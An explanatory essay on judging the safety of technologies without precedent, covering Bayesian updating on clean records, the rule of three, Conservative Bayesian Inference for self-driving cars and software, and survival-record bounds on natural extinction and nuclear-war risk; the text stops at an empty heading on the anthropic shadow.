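# Judging the safety of technologies that have no historical precedent

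## What it means for a technology to have no precedent

A precedent for a technology is a past case similar enough to help predict how the technology will behave. Most safety judgments rest on precedents. Insurers price car insurance using accident records from earlier years, and engineers know how steel bridges fail from past failures. For some technologies, such as schemes to cool the planet, engineered viruses or advanced artificial intelligence, past cases are few, only distantly similar or nonexistent, but people still have to decide whether to go ahead.

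When no disaster is on record, some people conclude that one is unlikely, and others conclude the opposite. NASA officials reasoned the first way before January 1986, when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch and its crew of seven died. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that officials often treated an earlier flight without failure as an argument for accepting the same risk again. He compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

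*Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) points out that over 150 years, average real income in the United Kingdom rose more than sevenfold and life expectancy doubled from about 40 to 80. Those figures already reflect the harm from every accident that new technology caused in that period, so the harms have so far been small compared with the benefits. The paper says that unprecedented risks that could threaten large parts of the globe or human survival may be an exception.

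Some people treat the lack of precedent as a reason for caution. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining DNA from different organisms. They asked researchers to stop such work until an international conference had assessed the hazards. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this was the first voluntary moratorium in science, and all scientists observed it, although many protested.

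Which conclusion is sound, if either is, depends on why no disaster is on record.

### Four reasons for an empty list of disasters

A technology has a clean record when people have used it a great deal without the harm in question. Recombinant DNA now has such a record. The moratorium on this research ended in February 1975, when scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed to resume under strict guidelines. Laboratories have since moved genes between organisms for five decades without causing any known epidemic.

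A technology can also lack a precedent because nobody has used it. In a case study printed with Beckstead and Ord's chapter, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describe a proposal to slow global warming by pumping sulphate aerosols into the high atmosphere. They warn that scientists poorly understand the long-term consequences. Nobody has done this on a planetary scale, so there are no successes or failures to count.

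A technology has an out-of-range record when it has been used only at a smaller scale, at lower power or in different conditions than those now planned. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster rocket joints depended on rubber seals called O-rings. The air temperature at launch was 36°F, which was 15 degrees lower than at the next coldest launch, according to the inquiry's findings as reported by the Los Angeles Times (1986). Engineers at Thiokol, the contractor, had recommended in writing against launching below 53°F, but the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the people who decided to launch did not know of that advice. They could point to a series of successful flights, but none had launched in such cold.

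Finally, the harm might leave nobody to record it. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses a speculation that if empty space is not in its most stable state, a high-energy collision in a particle accelerator might tip it into a lower one. A bubble of destruction would then spread at the speed of light. He notes that current physical theory seems to rule this out. But anyone who looks back over the history of accelerators will find no such event, whether the experiments are harmless or deadly.

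These descriptions apply to a combination of a technology, a particular harm and particular conditions. By the morning of the launch, the shuttle had launched repeatedly in mild weather without the loss of a vehicle, but never in freezing weather.

### How far a record should move a belief

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the difference between these cases exact. It has three ingredients. The prior is the probability that someone gives a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Between them stands the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the technology is dangerous, divided by how probable it is if the technology is safe. The rule is simplest in odds, where a 20% probability of danger becomes odds of 1 to 4:

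posterior odds of danger = likelihood ratio × prior odds of danger

A ratio below 1 lowers the odds of danger, a ratio above 1 raises them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose that a technology is either perfectly safe or carries a 1% chance of disaster at each use, independently of every other use. People use it 100 times without a disaster. If the technology is safe, the probability of this outcome was 1. If it is dangerous, the probability was 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.37, so the odds that the technology is dangerous fall to about 37% of what they were. Someone who initially put the probability of danger at 50% should now put it at about 27%. An initial probability of 10% should fall to about 4%, and one of 90% to about 77%.

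Before anyone has used a technology, it is certain to have caused no disasters, whether it is dangerous or safe. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the absence of disasters leaves everyone's prior estimate of the danger unchanged.

The ratio is also 1 after 100 successful uses if the disaster can happen only above some size, or below some temperature, that those uses never reached. A dangerous technology would have come through them exactly as a safe one would, so the successes don't help us tell which it is. Past uses are rarely this uninformative in practice. The Los Angeles Times reported that four of 21 shuttle launches at 61°F or warmer showed heat damage to the O-rings, while every launch below 61°F showed some. The flights that returned safely therefore gave grounds for alarm about launching in colder weather.

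For a harm that would leave no observers, the right ratio is disputed, because only people whose world survived can calculate it. Bostrom notes that even if natural disasters often sterilise planets like Earth, nobody should expect to find themselves living on a sterilised planet. He left open how to correct for this because the method for doing so did not yet exist.

The example also depends on the size of the danger. If the suspected chance of disaster had been 1 in 10,000 per use, the ratio after 100 quiet uses would have been 0.99, and the clean record would have changed almost nobody's mind. How small a danger a run of successes can exclude is a separate statistical problem. A single disaster, however, would settle the matter, since a perfectly safe technology cannot produce one.

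"It has never happened, so it is unlikely" can be a fair inference from a clean record, but it is a mistake when there is no record or when the harm could not have appeared under the conditions recorded. "Nobody has tried it, so beware" has some merit. Novelty is not evidence of danger here, because a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the probability of danger unchanged. But suppose two technologies each start with a 50% probability of being dangerous, and a hundred clean uses lower that probability to 27% for one of them. The untried one stays at 50%, so it is reasonable to be warier of it.

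### Low estimates and uncertain ones

Without precedents, the prior probability may come from little more than someone's judgment. If it does, how well founded it is matters as well as how large it is.

The economist Frank Knight illustrated the point with an urn of red and black balls in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). One man knows only that the urn contains both colors. Another knows that there are three red balls for every black one. If they have to bet on the next draw, the first man must treat the chances as even, and the second will put red at 75%. Both numbers are usable, but the first man's reflects only his ignorance. Knight argued that people make an estimate and separately judge how good it is, and that what they do depends on both.

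In safety, this distinction separates a low estimate of risk from a well-supported one. Suppose two technologies each have an estimated 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster at the next use. The first estimate comes from millions of past uses. The second is a guess that combines a 90% probability that the technology is perfectly safe with a 10% probability that it has the 1% risk per use of the earlier example. The two estimates are equivalent for the next use alone, and Knight says that whether an uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference to an isolated decision. But new evidence changes the second estimate much more than the first. It falls to about 1 in 2,600 after 100 uses without a disaster and rises to 1 in 100 after a single disaster, while the first hardly moves in either case.

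The failure estimate for the space shuttle's main engines was shaky. According to Feynman, NASA's management put the probability of failure at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at the manufacturer said 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall center said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. Management's figure was low, but informed people disagreed by a factor of a thousand, so it was too uncertain to be reassuring.

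Knight reserved the word "risk" for situations where people know how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for situations too close to unique for anyone to form such a group. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory, who doesn't have enough similar decisions to work out the chance that he is wrong. Economists now speak of Knightian uncertainty when the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. Failing to think of an outcome at all is a different problem, and *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes this distinction in the case of advanced AI.

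A technology without precedent looks like a perfect case of Knightian uncertainty, though Knight did not draw the boundary sharply. He wrote that nothing is absolutely unique, and that anyone willing to accept a loose enough similarity can put together a class of past cases. A looser class, however, supports a weaker inference.

Under Knightian uncertainty, nobody can defend a particular prior or the figure of 1% per use in the 100-uses example. A clean record lowers the odds of danger, but nobody can say with confidence by how much. The two ratios of exactly 1 still hold, because they don't depend on the size of the danger. So an untried technology's lack of accidents is no evidence that it is safe, even when every number in the problem is unknown.

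People disagree about whether to put a number on the risk in such cases anyway. Bostrom holds that people have no choice but to act on their best subjective estimate. He gives the example of the first atomic bomb, which some of its builders feared might ignite the atmosphere. That was physically impossible, but they did not know it beforehand, so in his view the test carried a real risk at the time. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the research field that grew up around such dangers, objects that the field has not established how to compare risks backed by different amounts of evidence. Both points seem right. A decision needs some estimate, if only an implicit one, and the objection applies when someone ranks a guess against a measured frequency as though they were the same kind of estimate.

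### When the first failure may be the last

In ordinary engineering, a bad initial estimate is tolerable because engineers can correct it as they gain experience with the technology. Feynman described the shuttle's main engine as built "at the edge of, or outside of, previous engineering experience". The engines failed seriously perhaps 16 times in about 250,000 seconds of running time. Thirteen of those failures came in the first half of that time and three in the second, as engineers traced the faults and fixed many of them. Solid-fuel rockets failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25, but that count includes the early flights of new designs, which tend to fail more often while their builders are still learning from the failures. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs.

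Bostrom argues that people cannot learn to manage existential risks by trial and error. He defines these as risks where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People learned to handle poisonous foods, car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters because these happened many times and humanity as a whole survived even the worst of them. An existential disaster would leave no chance to try again. Societies would therefore have to foresee the danger and pay for prevention before any demonstration that it is real. He expects them to find this hard, partly because people struggle to take seriously a kind of disaster they have never witnessed.

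If a technology's true risk of disaster is 1% per use, there is a 63% chance of at least one disaster within 100 uses, and only that disaster would prove the danger. A rocket engine's failure reveals its fault, but after an existential disaster nobody could use the proof. Nor could anyone spread the loss over many cases, as an insurer does. Knight thought that sensible people hardly ever treat a single gamble as isolated unless it stakes someone's whole fortune or life.

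One objection to a rule against waiting for proof is that it would block everything, since someone with enough imagination can describe how almost any invention might end the world. Bostrom is somewhat exposed to this objection because he relies on subjective probability, which counts the burning atmosphere as a genuine risk. Beckstead and Ord agree with him that governments cannot rely on trial and error here and should investigate potential threats even when these are highly speculative. But they demand all reasonable precautions only for risks with "a sufficient baseline of scientific plausibility". That limit is sensible, though much of the argument then becomes about what counts as plausible.

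The argument is also strongest for extinction and gradually weakens for less final harms, many of which are still hard to reverse. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh note that if countries began to cool the planet with aerosols and then suddenly stopped, temperatures might rise catastrophically fast. People would still be there to see that the experiment had gone wrong, but they might be unable to end it safely.

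## How much safety a record without accidents can show

A hundred uses without a disaster are some evidence against a suspected risk of 1% per use, but almost none against a risk of 1 in 10,000. Statisticians have a quick way to work out which levels of risk a clean record makes implausible.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every use of a technology has the same probability p of failure and that no use affects any other. The probability of getting through one use safely is 1 − p, so the probability of getting through n uses is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the luckier a spotless record would have to be. A common convention is to stop at the value of p for which such luck would occur only 5% of the time:

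(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 100 uses without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on the probability of failure is about 3%, and after a million it is about 3 in a million.

J. A. Hanley and A. Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in 1983. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells one of their examples. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up on a scan, and about 15 in every 10,000 patients have a serious reaction to it. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. Under the rule, the upper limit on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the known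 risk of the old one. The old agent would also cause no serious reactions in 167 patients about 78% of the time, so there is not yet good evidence that the new one is any better.

Surgeons have drawn stronger conclusions from less evidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) collected published series of keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gallbladder. None of the series reported the complication that most worried surgeons, damage to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the rule of three gave an upper limit on the risk of between 0.4% and 12% per operation. Eypasch and colleagues called it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend a technique based on one such series.

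The limit of 12 in 100 is higher because there were fewer patients, and doesn't show that they were in more danger. Confusing an upper limit with an estimate also causes trouble in drug regulation. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, when a side effect is first discovered after a drug has gone on sale, regulators want companies to calculate its frequency by applying the rule of three to the size of the earlier trials, which can make a rare side effect look more common than it is. Another problem is that adding limits together gives a total that is too high. If a machine with three essential parts runs 1,000 times without a failure, the rule gives a limit of 0.3% for the whole machine, but 0.9% if it is applied to each part and the results are added. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule for compounding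 pessimism in this way.

"95% confidence" here means that if the true risk were above the limit, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the risk has a 95% probability of being below the limit. That would be a posterior probability, which requires a prior to calculate.

For a danger that is present all the time, the record is measured in length of time instead of number of uses. If failures occur at a constant average rate μ, the probability of none in a time t is e^(−μt). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on μ of about 3/t, at 95% confidence. From a plant's 30 years without an accident, an engineer can therefore rule out only rates above about one accident in ten years. Arguments from how long humanity has survived start from the same formula, but selection effects complicate its use.

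### Requirements beyond the reach of testing

The rule can also be used to work out how much testing a safety claim needs. Showing that failures are rarer than 1 in N uses requires observing about 3N uses without a failure. This is practical for modest claims, but engineers of safety-critical software realised decades ago that it is hopeless for the most demanding ones.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that their thinking began with a requirement that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. A thousand copies running day and night would need more than three centuries. Their original article, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), observes that usually nobody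 rigorously demonstrates that software in the most critical roles meets such requirements. The software may well be that good, but running it for any practical length of time cannot distinguish it from software a thousand times worse.

Self-driving cars face a milder form of the problem. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) starts from a widely cited study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. RAND calculated that a self-driving car would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. The rule of three gives the same figure. By 2020, the self-driving company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads. Even without a death, a record of that length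 could only have shown, with the same confidence, that the fatality rate was no more than about 14 times the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the upper limit would still be nearly three times the human rate.

Waymo had also driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation, far more than RAND's figure. But simulated miles are evidence of safety only to the extent that the simulator reproduces the causes of fatal crashes on real roads, and showing that it does requires separate evidence.

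Safety can be shown in far fewer miles when the events are common. If human drivers have some type of minor collision once in a million miles, a fleet needs only 3 million miles without one to show that it does no worse. Road records can therefore show whether a fleet matches human drivers on everyday crashes long before they can show the same for deaths.

Real fleets have accidents, and these considerably increase the number of miles needed to support a safety claim. RAND also estimated that showing self-driving cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a fleet just meeting that standard would have about 43 fatal events over that distance.

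### Why the starting belief matters so much

People who start with different opinions about a technology's safety soon come to agree when a test produces many failures, but much less so when it produces none. Winkler and colleagues show how much less by applying Bayes's rule to the 167 patients with several priors that statisticians call noninformative, because they are meant to add nothing to the data. One of these priors treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and gives nearly the same 1.8% limit as the rule of three. Others put more of the initial weight on failure probabilities close to 0 and 1. Since none of the patients had a failure, the values near 1 are ruled out and most of the remaining weight is near 0, so the limit can come out as close to 0 as anyone likes. The safety estimate for the drug therefore depends on which prior is used, even though all of them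 can be defended as neutral.

None of these priors is plausible either, since each assigns a 50% probability to the new agent harming more than half of all patients. Winkler and colleagues recommend basing the prior on what doctors know. They suggest one with an average risk of 0.15%, the figure for the old agent, and a 95% probability that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the estimated risk falls to 0.022% and the upper limit to 0.11%.

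That is a sevenfold drop in estimated risk from a result that the old agent would have produced 78% of the time. Most of the drop comes from the shape of the curve fitted to those two judgments. The curve puts a lot of probability on risks very close to zero, which the two judgments did not require. A different curve through the same two points could have given a noticeably different answer.

They do make a strong case that deliberate pessimism can backfire. An assumption that is cautious when answering one question can understate the danger when used for another, as an example from the family of one of them shows. A newborn girl, Casey, was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. To estimate how likely she was to have it, her parents needed to know how often the test gave false alarms. The rule of three put that rate at no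 more than 3 in 13,000. Using this upper limit made it easy to dismiss her result as a false alarm, and the probability that she was ill came out at about 2%. With a prior based on medical experts' knowledge of the test, it was about 5%.

### Conservative Bayesian Inference

The difficulty is to use prior knowledge without assuming more than anyone knows. Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced a method for this, Conservative Bayesian Inference, in 2011. Zhao and colleagues have since applied it to self-driving cars.

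An assessor begins by writing down only what the evidence can support. Engineers usually design a system to a goal well beyond what the regulator requires, and the assessor might be 90% confident, before any testing in the field, that they have met it. That confidence could come from the fraction of similar systems, checked in similar ways, that turned out to have no safety faults after long use. The assessor can also say that the failure rate is above zero, since a tyre can burst however good the software is. The remaining 10% is the probability that the system has missed the goal, and the assessor claims to know nothing more about that case.

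Infinitely many complete priors fit this description. The method uses the one that gives the least support to the safety claim. After a test without failures, this worst-case prior puts all its probability on just two failure rates. The 90% goes exactly on the engineering goal, because that is the highest failure rate consistent with having met it. The other 10% goes just above the required rate, because a bad system is hardest to detect when it only just misses the requirement. A long test would almost immediately expose a system that fails every tenth time.

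Applying Bayes's rule to these two points gives a floor under the assessor's confidence:

confidence ≥ θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Here θ is the prior confidence that the system meets the goal ε, p is the required rate, and n is the number of uses without a failure.

Suppose the requirement is at most 1 failure in a million uses, the goal was 1 in 100 million, and the system has completed a million uses without failing. The probability of this record is 0.99 for a system exactly at the goal and 0.37 for one exactly at the required rate. If the assessor was 90% confident beforehand that the system met the goal, the top of the fraction is 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.891, and the bottom is 0.891 + 0.1 × 0.37, or about 0.928. The assessor can therefore be at least 96% confident that the system meets the requirement. With 10% prior confidence and the same record, the guaranteed minimum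 is only 23%.

| Prior confidence in the goal | After 1 million uses | After 3 million | After 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 73% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 23% | 68% | over 99.9% |

The prior dominates while the test is short relative to the claim, but after ten million uses, assessors with different priors reach similar conclusions. After 3 million uses, the number the rule of three requires, the assessor who started with even odds reaches the 95% shown in the middle row. In this example, someone who reads the rule's "95% confidence" as a 95% probability implicitly assumes a 50% chance, before any testing, that the engineers had met a goal a hundred times stricter than the requirement. That is a high chance to assume for an untried technology and a low one for a well-verified technology.

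The same calculation can raise or lower RAND's mileage, depending on how confident the assessor is beforehand. Zhao and colleagues set the goal at a hundred times safer than human drivers. To be 95% confident that a car is at least as safe as a human driver, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that it meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a fatality, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

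In the first case, though, most of the confidence came before the car reached the road. The million uses in the worked example raised confidence from 90% to 96%, so the claim is only as good as the reasons for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of those reasons could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional methods even when the driving software is a neural network that they can't verify that way. For a technology unlike any other, "similar systems, checked in similar ways" may not exist.

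Strong prior confidence doesn't make the most extreme requirements practical to test either. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours and an engineering goal a hundred times stricter, 90% prior confidence that the system meets the goal reduces the test from about 340,000 years to about 86,000. However long the test runs, the method never supports a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor's stated beliefs allow for a system that only just meets it.

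Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular question. The worst-case prior for one question, such as whether the failure rate is below a limit, is not the worst case for another, such as whether the next thousand uses will go well. Anyone who uses the same prior for both can end up too optimistic.

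### When the future is not like the test

All these calculations assume that the system and its operating conditions stay the same, that people notice any failures, and that one use does not affect the next.

Engineers constantly change what they are testing. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality before its maker updates the software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, all the old miles count and the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, the new version needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. That is more than the 69 million the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor was already 90% confident that the old version met its engineering goal. The only evidence for the new version is its probable resemblance to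 the old one. Makers of AI models replace them often, so they would repeatedly have to discount their earlier evidence.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) note in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that if a test car killed someone, the redesign that followed could make the data gathered so far obsolete.

A change of surroundings can be treated mathematically like a change of software. If a car has proved itself in one city and its maker wants to move it to another, the old miles count only as far as the assessor trusts that the second city is no harder. An extremely long record can even weaken the case for the move. As miles without a death accumulate in the first city, they increasingly suggest that the car is exceptionally safe there, but they don't show whether the second city is different. Under the worst-case prior, that doubt grows as the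 others shrink. The shuttle's flights in mild weather were likewise taken as evidence of safety in a different climate, where they should have counted for almost nothing.

Unnoticed failures also weaken a clean record, because it limits only the rate of failures that someone would have seen. If monitoring catches only half of all failures, the upper limit given by the rule of three doubles. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which gives advice on summarising medical trials, tells readers who meet the phrase "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly researchers looked, how many patients there were, and how long the patients were followed. A trial that follows 10,000 people for a month can reveal little about cancers that take ten years to appear.

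Independence is the hardest assumption to check. Failures often come in clusters, because a storm or a corrupted memory can cause one mistake after another. As an extreme case, suppose a million uses fall into 1,000 batches, and all the uses in a batch succeed or fail together. There are then effectively 1,000 trials, and the limit on the risk is 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in a million.

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) extended Conservative Bayesian Inference to an assessor who doubts that the trials are independent. They found that unless the assessor starts with enough confidence in the system, testing is futile because good results eventually make the assessor less confident. In some scenarios, a test without any failures was less reassuring than one with a few. A reliable system would produce a very long run without failures,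 but so would an unreliable one whose failures came in rare, dense bursts, if none had started yet. A few scattered failures can be more reassuring because they are evidence against such bursts.

These worst-case results show how little safety a clean record can guarantee when an assessor cannot rule out long lucky spells. They are not a reason to welcome failures. Such spells may be a far-fetched worry for ordinary products, but they are the obvious worry for a system that has operated only in calm conditions.

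### After the first failure

Until the first accident, it doesn't matter how detailed the records are, because a log of successes can leave out very little. The detail starts to matter once an accident occurs, according to Salako and Muhammad's *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026).

Salako and Muhammad consider software that monitors a self-driving car's decisions and either allows each one or intervenes. The software can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. A detailed log records which type of failure occurred, while a coarse log records only that the software failed. They calculate how much testing an assessor would need to reach 95% confidence with each type of log, and find that the amount is the same for both when no failures occur.

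They then added a single failure and asked how many further successes would restore the lost confidence. With the coarse log, the number levelled off once the earlier record was very long. For a goal of about 1 failure in 9 billion decisions, it levelled off at roughly 9 billion, though some shorter records need more. With the detailed log, the answer depended on what the assessor already knew. An assessor who knew only that the software's total failure rate was above zero could never regain confidence, however long the test went on. One who could put a minimum on the rate of each type of failure could regain it, but after an initial run of about 900 billion successes this took around 10 trillion more, about a thousand times as many as with the coarse log.

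Counterintuitively, knowing more makes the assessor's position worse here, because the assessor has to consider the worst case that their beliefs allow. The first assessor's beliefs allow for the possibility that good software practically never misses a danger and that its rare errors are all false alarms. If that is true and the failure was a missed danger, the software is almost certainly bad, because good software would almost never fail that way. The coarse log doesn't show which kind of error occurred, so the error could still have come from good software. The confidence that the assessor recovers with the coarse log is therefore unjustified, since it depends on not having looked at what went wrong.

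The sizes of these gaps depend on assumptions that few real assessors would hold so strictly, and Salako and Muhammad describe their targets as illustrative. They also assume that someone can reliably judge each failure afterwards, which is difficult when the software has intervened and nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. Even so, a company that records only the number of incidents may no longer be able to tell, after its first serious one, how much safety its earlier record shows.

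### Letting small deployments justify larger ones

If nobody can test a car for hundreds of millions of miles before selling it, much of the evidence has to come from using it. In 2022, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini proposed a method for this called confidence bootstrapping. As Salako and Muhammad summarise it, the operator releases the system in stages and uses Conservative Bayesian Inference to calculate a minimum probability of getting through each stage without a failure. Each stage without a failure raises that minimum, which can justify a larger next stage.

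The formula in Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper shows how this works in a simple case. Take an assessor who is 90% confident that a car's risk of a fatal failure is negligible and who knows nothing about the other 10%. Before the first mile, the worst case is a car that is certain to fail at once, so the guaranteed chance of a safe first stage is 90%, however short that stage is. Once the fleet has covered some distance safely, that case is ruled out, and the guarantee depends on the length of the next stage relative to the distance already covered. The chance of completing the next stage without a fatal failure is at least 97% if it is as long as the record so far, 99.6% if it is a tenth as long, and about 93% if it is ten times as long.

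The total risk over all the stages can still approach 10%, because the assessor began with that much doubt and staging does not make the car any safer. But with staging, few people are exposed while the doubt is greatest, and an operator can stop after a failure before the fleet has grown. The public is still taking part in the test during the early stages, however small the fleet.

The method also works only if people can survive, contain and recognise the first failure. It does not protect against a harm that appears only above a certain scale, such as a fault that is harmless in a hundred cars but blocks every road in a city when a hundred thousand cars share it.

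## What humanity's survival so far does and does not show

Humanity's survival is the longest safety record anyone can appeal to. Fossils from Ethiopia show that people with modern anatomy lived about 195,000 years ago, and no disaster has wiped out the species since. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this record to calculate how high that rate could plausibly be.

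"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" uses humanity's survival record to estimate how high the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes could be, leaving aside the dangers that people create. Another method would be to add up the chance of extinction from each known hazard, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but nobody can be sure that a list of hazards is complete. The survival record avoids this problem because humanity was exposed to undiscovered hazards as well as known ones.

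### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

Suppose natural causes have the same small chance μ of ending the species each year. The probability of humanity surviving t years is then e^(−μt), the same formula as for a plant that runs for decades without an accident.

Instead of using the common 5% cut-off, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare each possible rate with a very low one, a single extinction in 100 million years. At that rate a species would almost certainly last 200,000 years. The relative likelihood of a higher rate is the probability of lasting that long at the higher rate, divided by the probability at the very low one. It falls to one in ten when

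μ = ln(10) / 200,000

which is a yearly chance of about 1 in 87,000. If the true risk were higher than that, humanity would have needed better than one-in-ten luck to still be here. With a yearly risk above 1 in 14,000, it would have needed better than one-in-a-million luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore consider it likely that the natural risk is below 1 in 87,000 a year, and almost guaranteed that it is below 1 in 14,000.

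A longer record gives a lower limit:

| Start of the record | Length in years | Limit at one-in-ten luck | Limit at one-in-a-million luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

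The lower rows rest on the further assumption that earlier kinds of human faced roughly the same risks as people do now.

Converting a relative likelihood into a probability requires a starting belief about the risk of extinction. Someone who began almost certain that species like ours die out quickly could still believe it after seeing this record. But evidence from other species makes that starting belief hard to defend. Even the high estimates from mammal fossils put the typical extinction rate at about 1 in 560,000 a year, and the typical human-like species lasted between 600,000 and a million years.

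Some natural disasters happen more often than once in 87,000 years. One estimate puts eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material at about one every 17,000 years. If the limit is right, most of these eruptions cannot have come close to ending the species. This is consistent with archaeological evidence that human communities in South Africa thrived before and after the most severe eruption of the last two million years, which happened about 74,000 years ago.

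Beckstead and Ord made a similar calculation by century. Humans have lived through about 2,000 centuries. If each had carried a 1 in 500 chance of natural extinction, the probability of surviving them all would have been (1 − 1/500)^2,000, or about 1.8%. They repeated the calculation for *Homo erectus*, an ancestor that lasted about 18,000 centuries, using a risk of 1 in 5,000 per century. They gave the probability of surviving that long as less than 2%. The correct figure is about 2.7%, but the error makes little difference to the argument.

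### Seventy-seven years with nuclear weapons

These limits cover only risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that no similar guarantee exists for risks our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear and biological warfare. The Stone Age would have been free of nuclear war however dangerous nuclear weapons are, so those years have a likelihood ratio of 1 and drop out of the calculation.

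Some natural hazards have also changed. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites a warning by the risk researcher Seth Baum that the survival record does not reflect the fragility of modern civilisation. A disease that once killed off a single isolated group could now spread by plane. The old limit still helps a little, because anyone who claims that natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also claim that modern conditions have multiplied the risk at least 14 times, or 870 times if the limit for the whole genus *Homo* is right.

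For nuclear war, the record starts in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb and became the second state with nuclear weapons. By 2026 the world had gone 77 years without a nuclear war between nuclear-armed states. At the same one-in-ten standard, the limit is ln(10)/77, or about 3% a year. At the one-in-a-million standard, it is about 16% a year. The one-in-ten standard therefore does not rule out a constant risk just under 3% a year, which would make a nuclear war about 95% likely within a century.

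The 3% limit is about 2,600 times the limit for natural extinction, but that ratio is just 200,000 years divided by 77 years. It would be the same if nuclear war were practically impossible. The higher limit is therefore not evidence that nuclear war is likely, only that 77 years are too few to establish that it is unlikely. The limit also applies to the average risk over the period, which may differ from the risk today. The world's stock of warheads, for example, peaked at over 70,000 in the 1980s and has since fallen to about 12,500.

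Nuclear war and extinction are also different events. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins judge that a nuclear war would be unlikely to cause extinction directly, although it would severely weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats. Comparing the limit for war with the limits for natural extinction therefore requires the probability that a nuclear war leads to extinction, which no record contains. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use 0.1% as an illustration. At that probability, the limit of 3% a year for war implies a limit of about 1 in 33,000 a year for extinction by war, which lies between their two limits for natural extinction.

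The paper combines the 0.1% chance that a nuclear war would cause extinction with President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 were between one in three and even. This gives a chance of extinction of at least 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times the 1 in 14,000 limit on natural risk. The paper concludes that man-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, but describes this conclusion as relying far more on speculation. That is plausible, but these numbers support it only weakly, because the 0.1% is an assumption and Kennedy was describing an exceptional year.

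### The anthropic shadow

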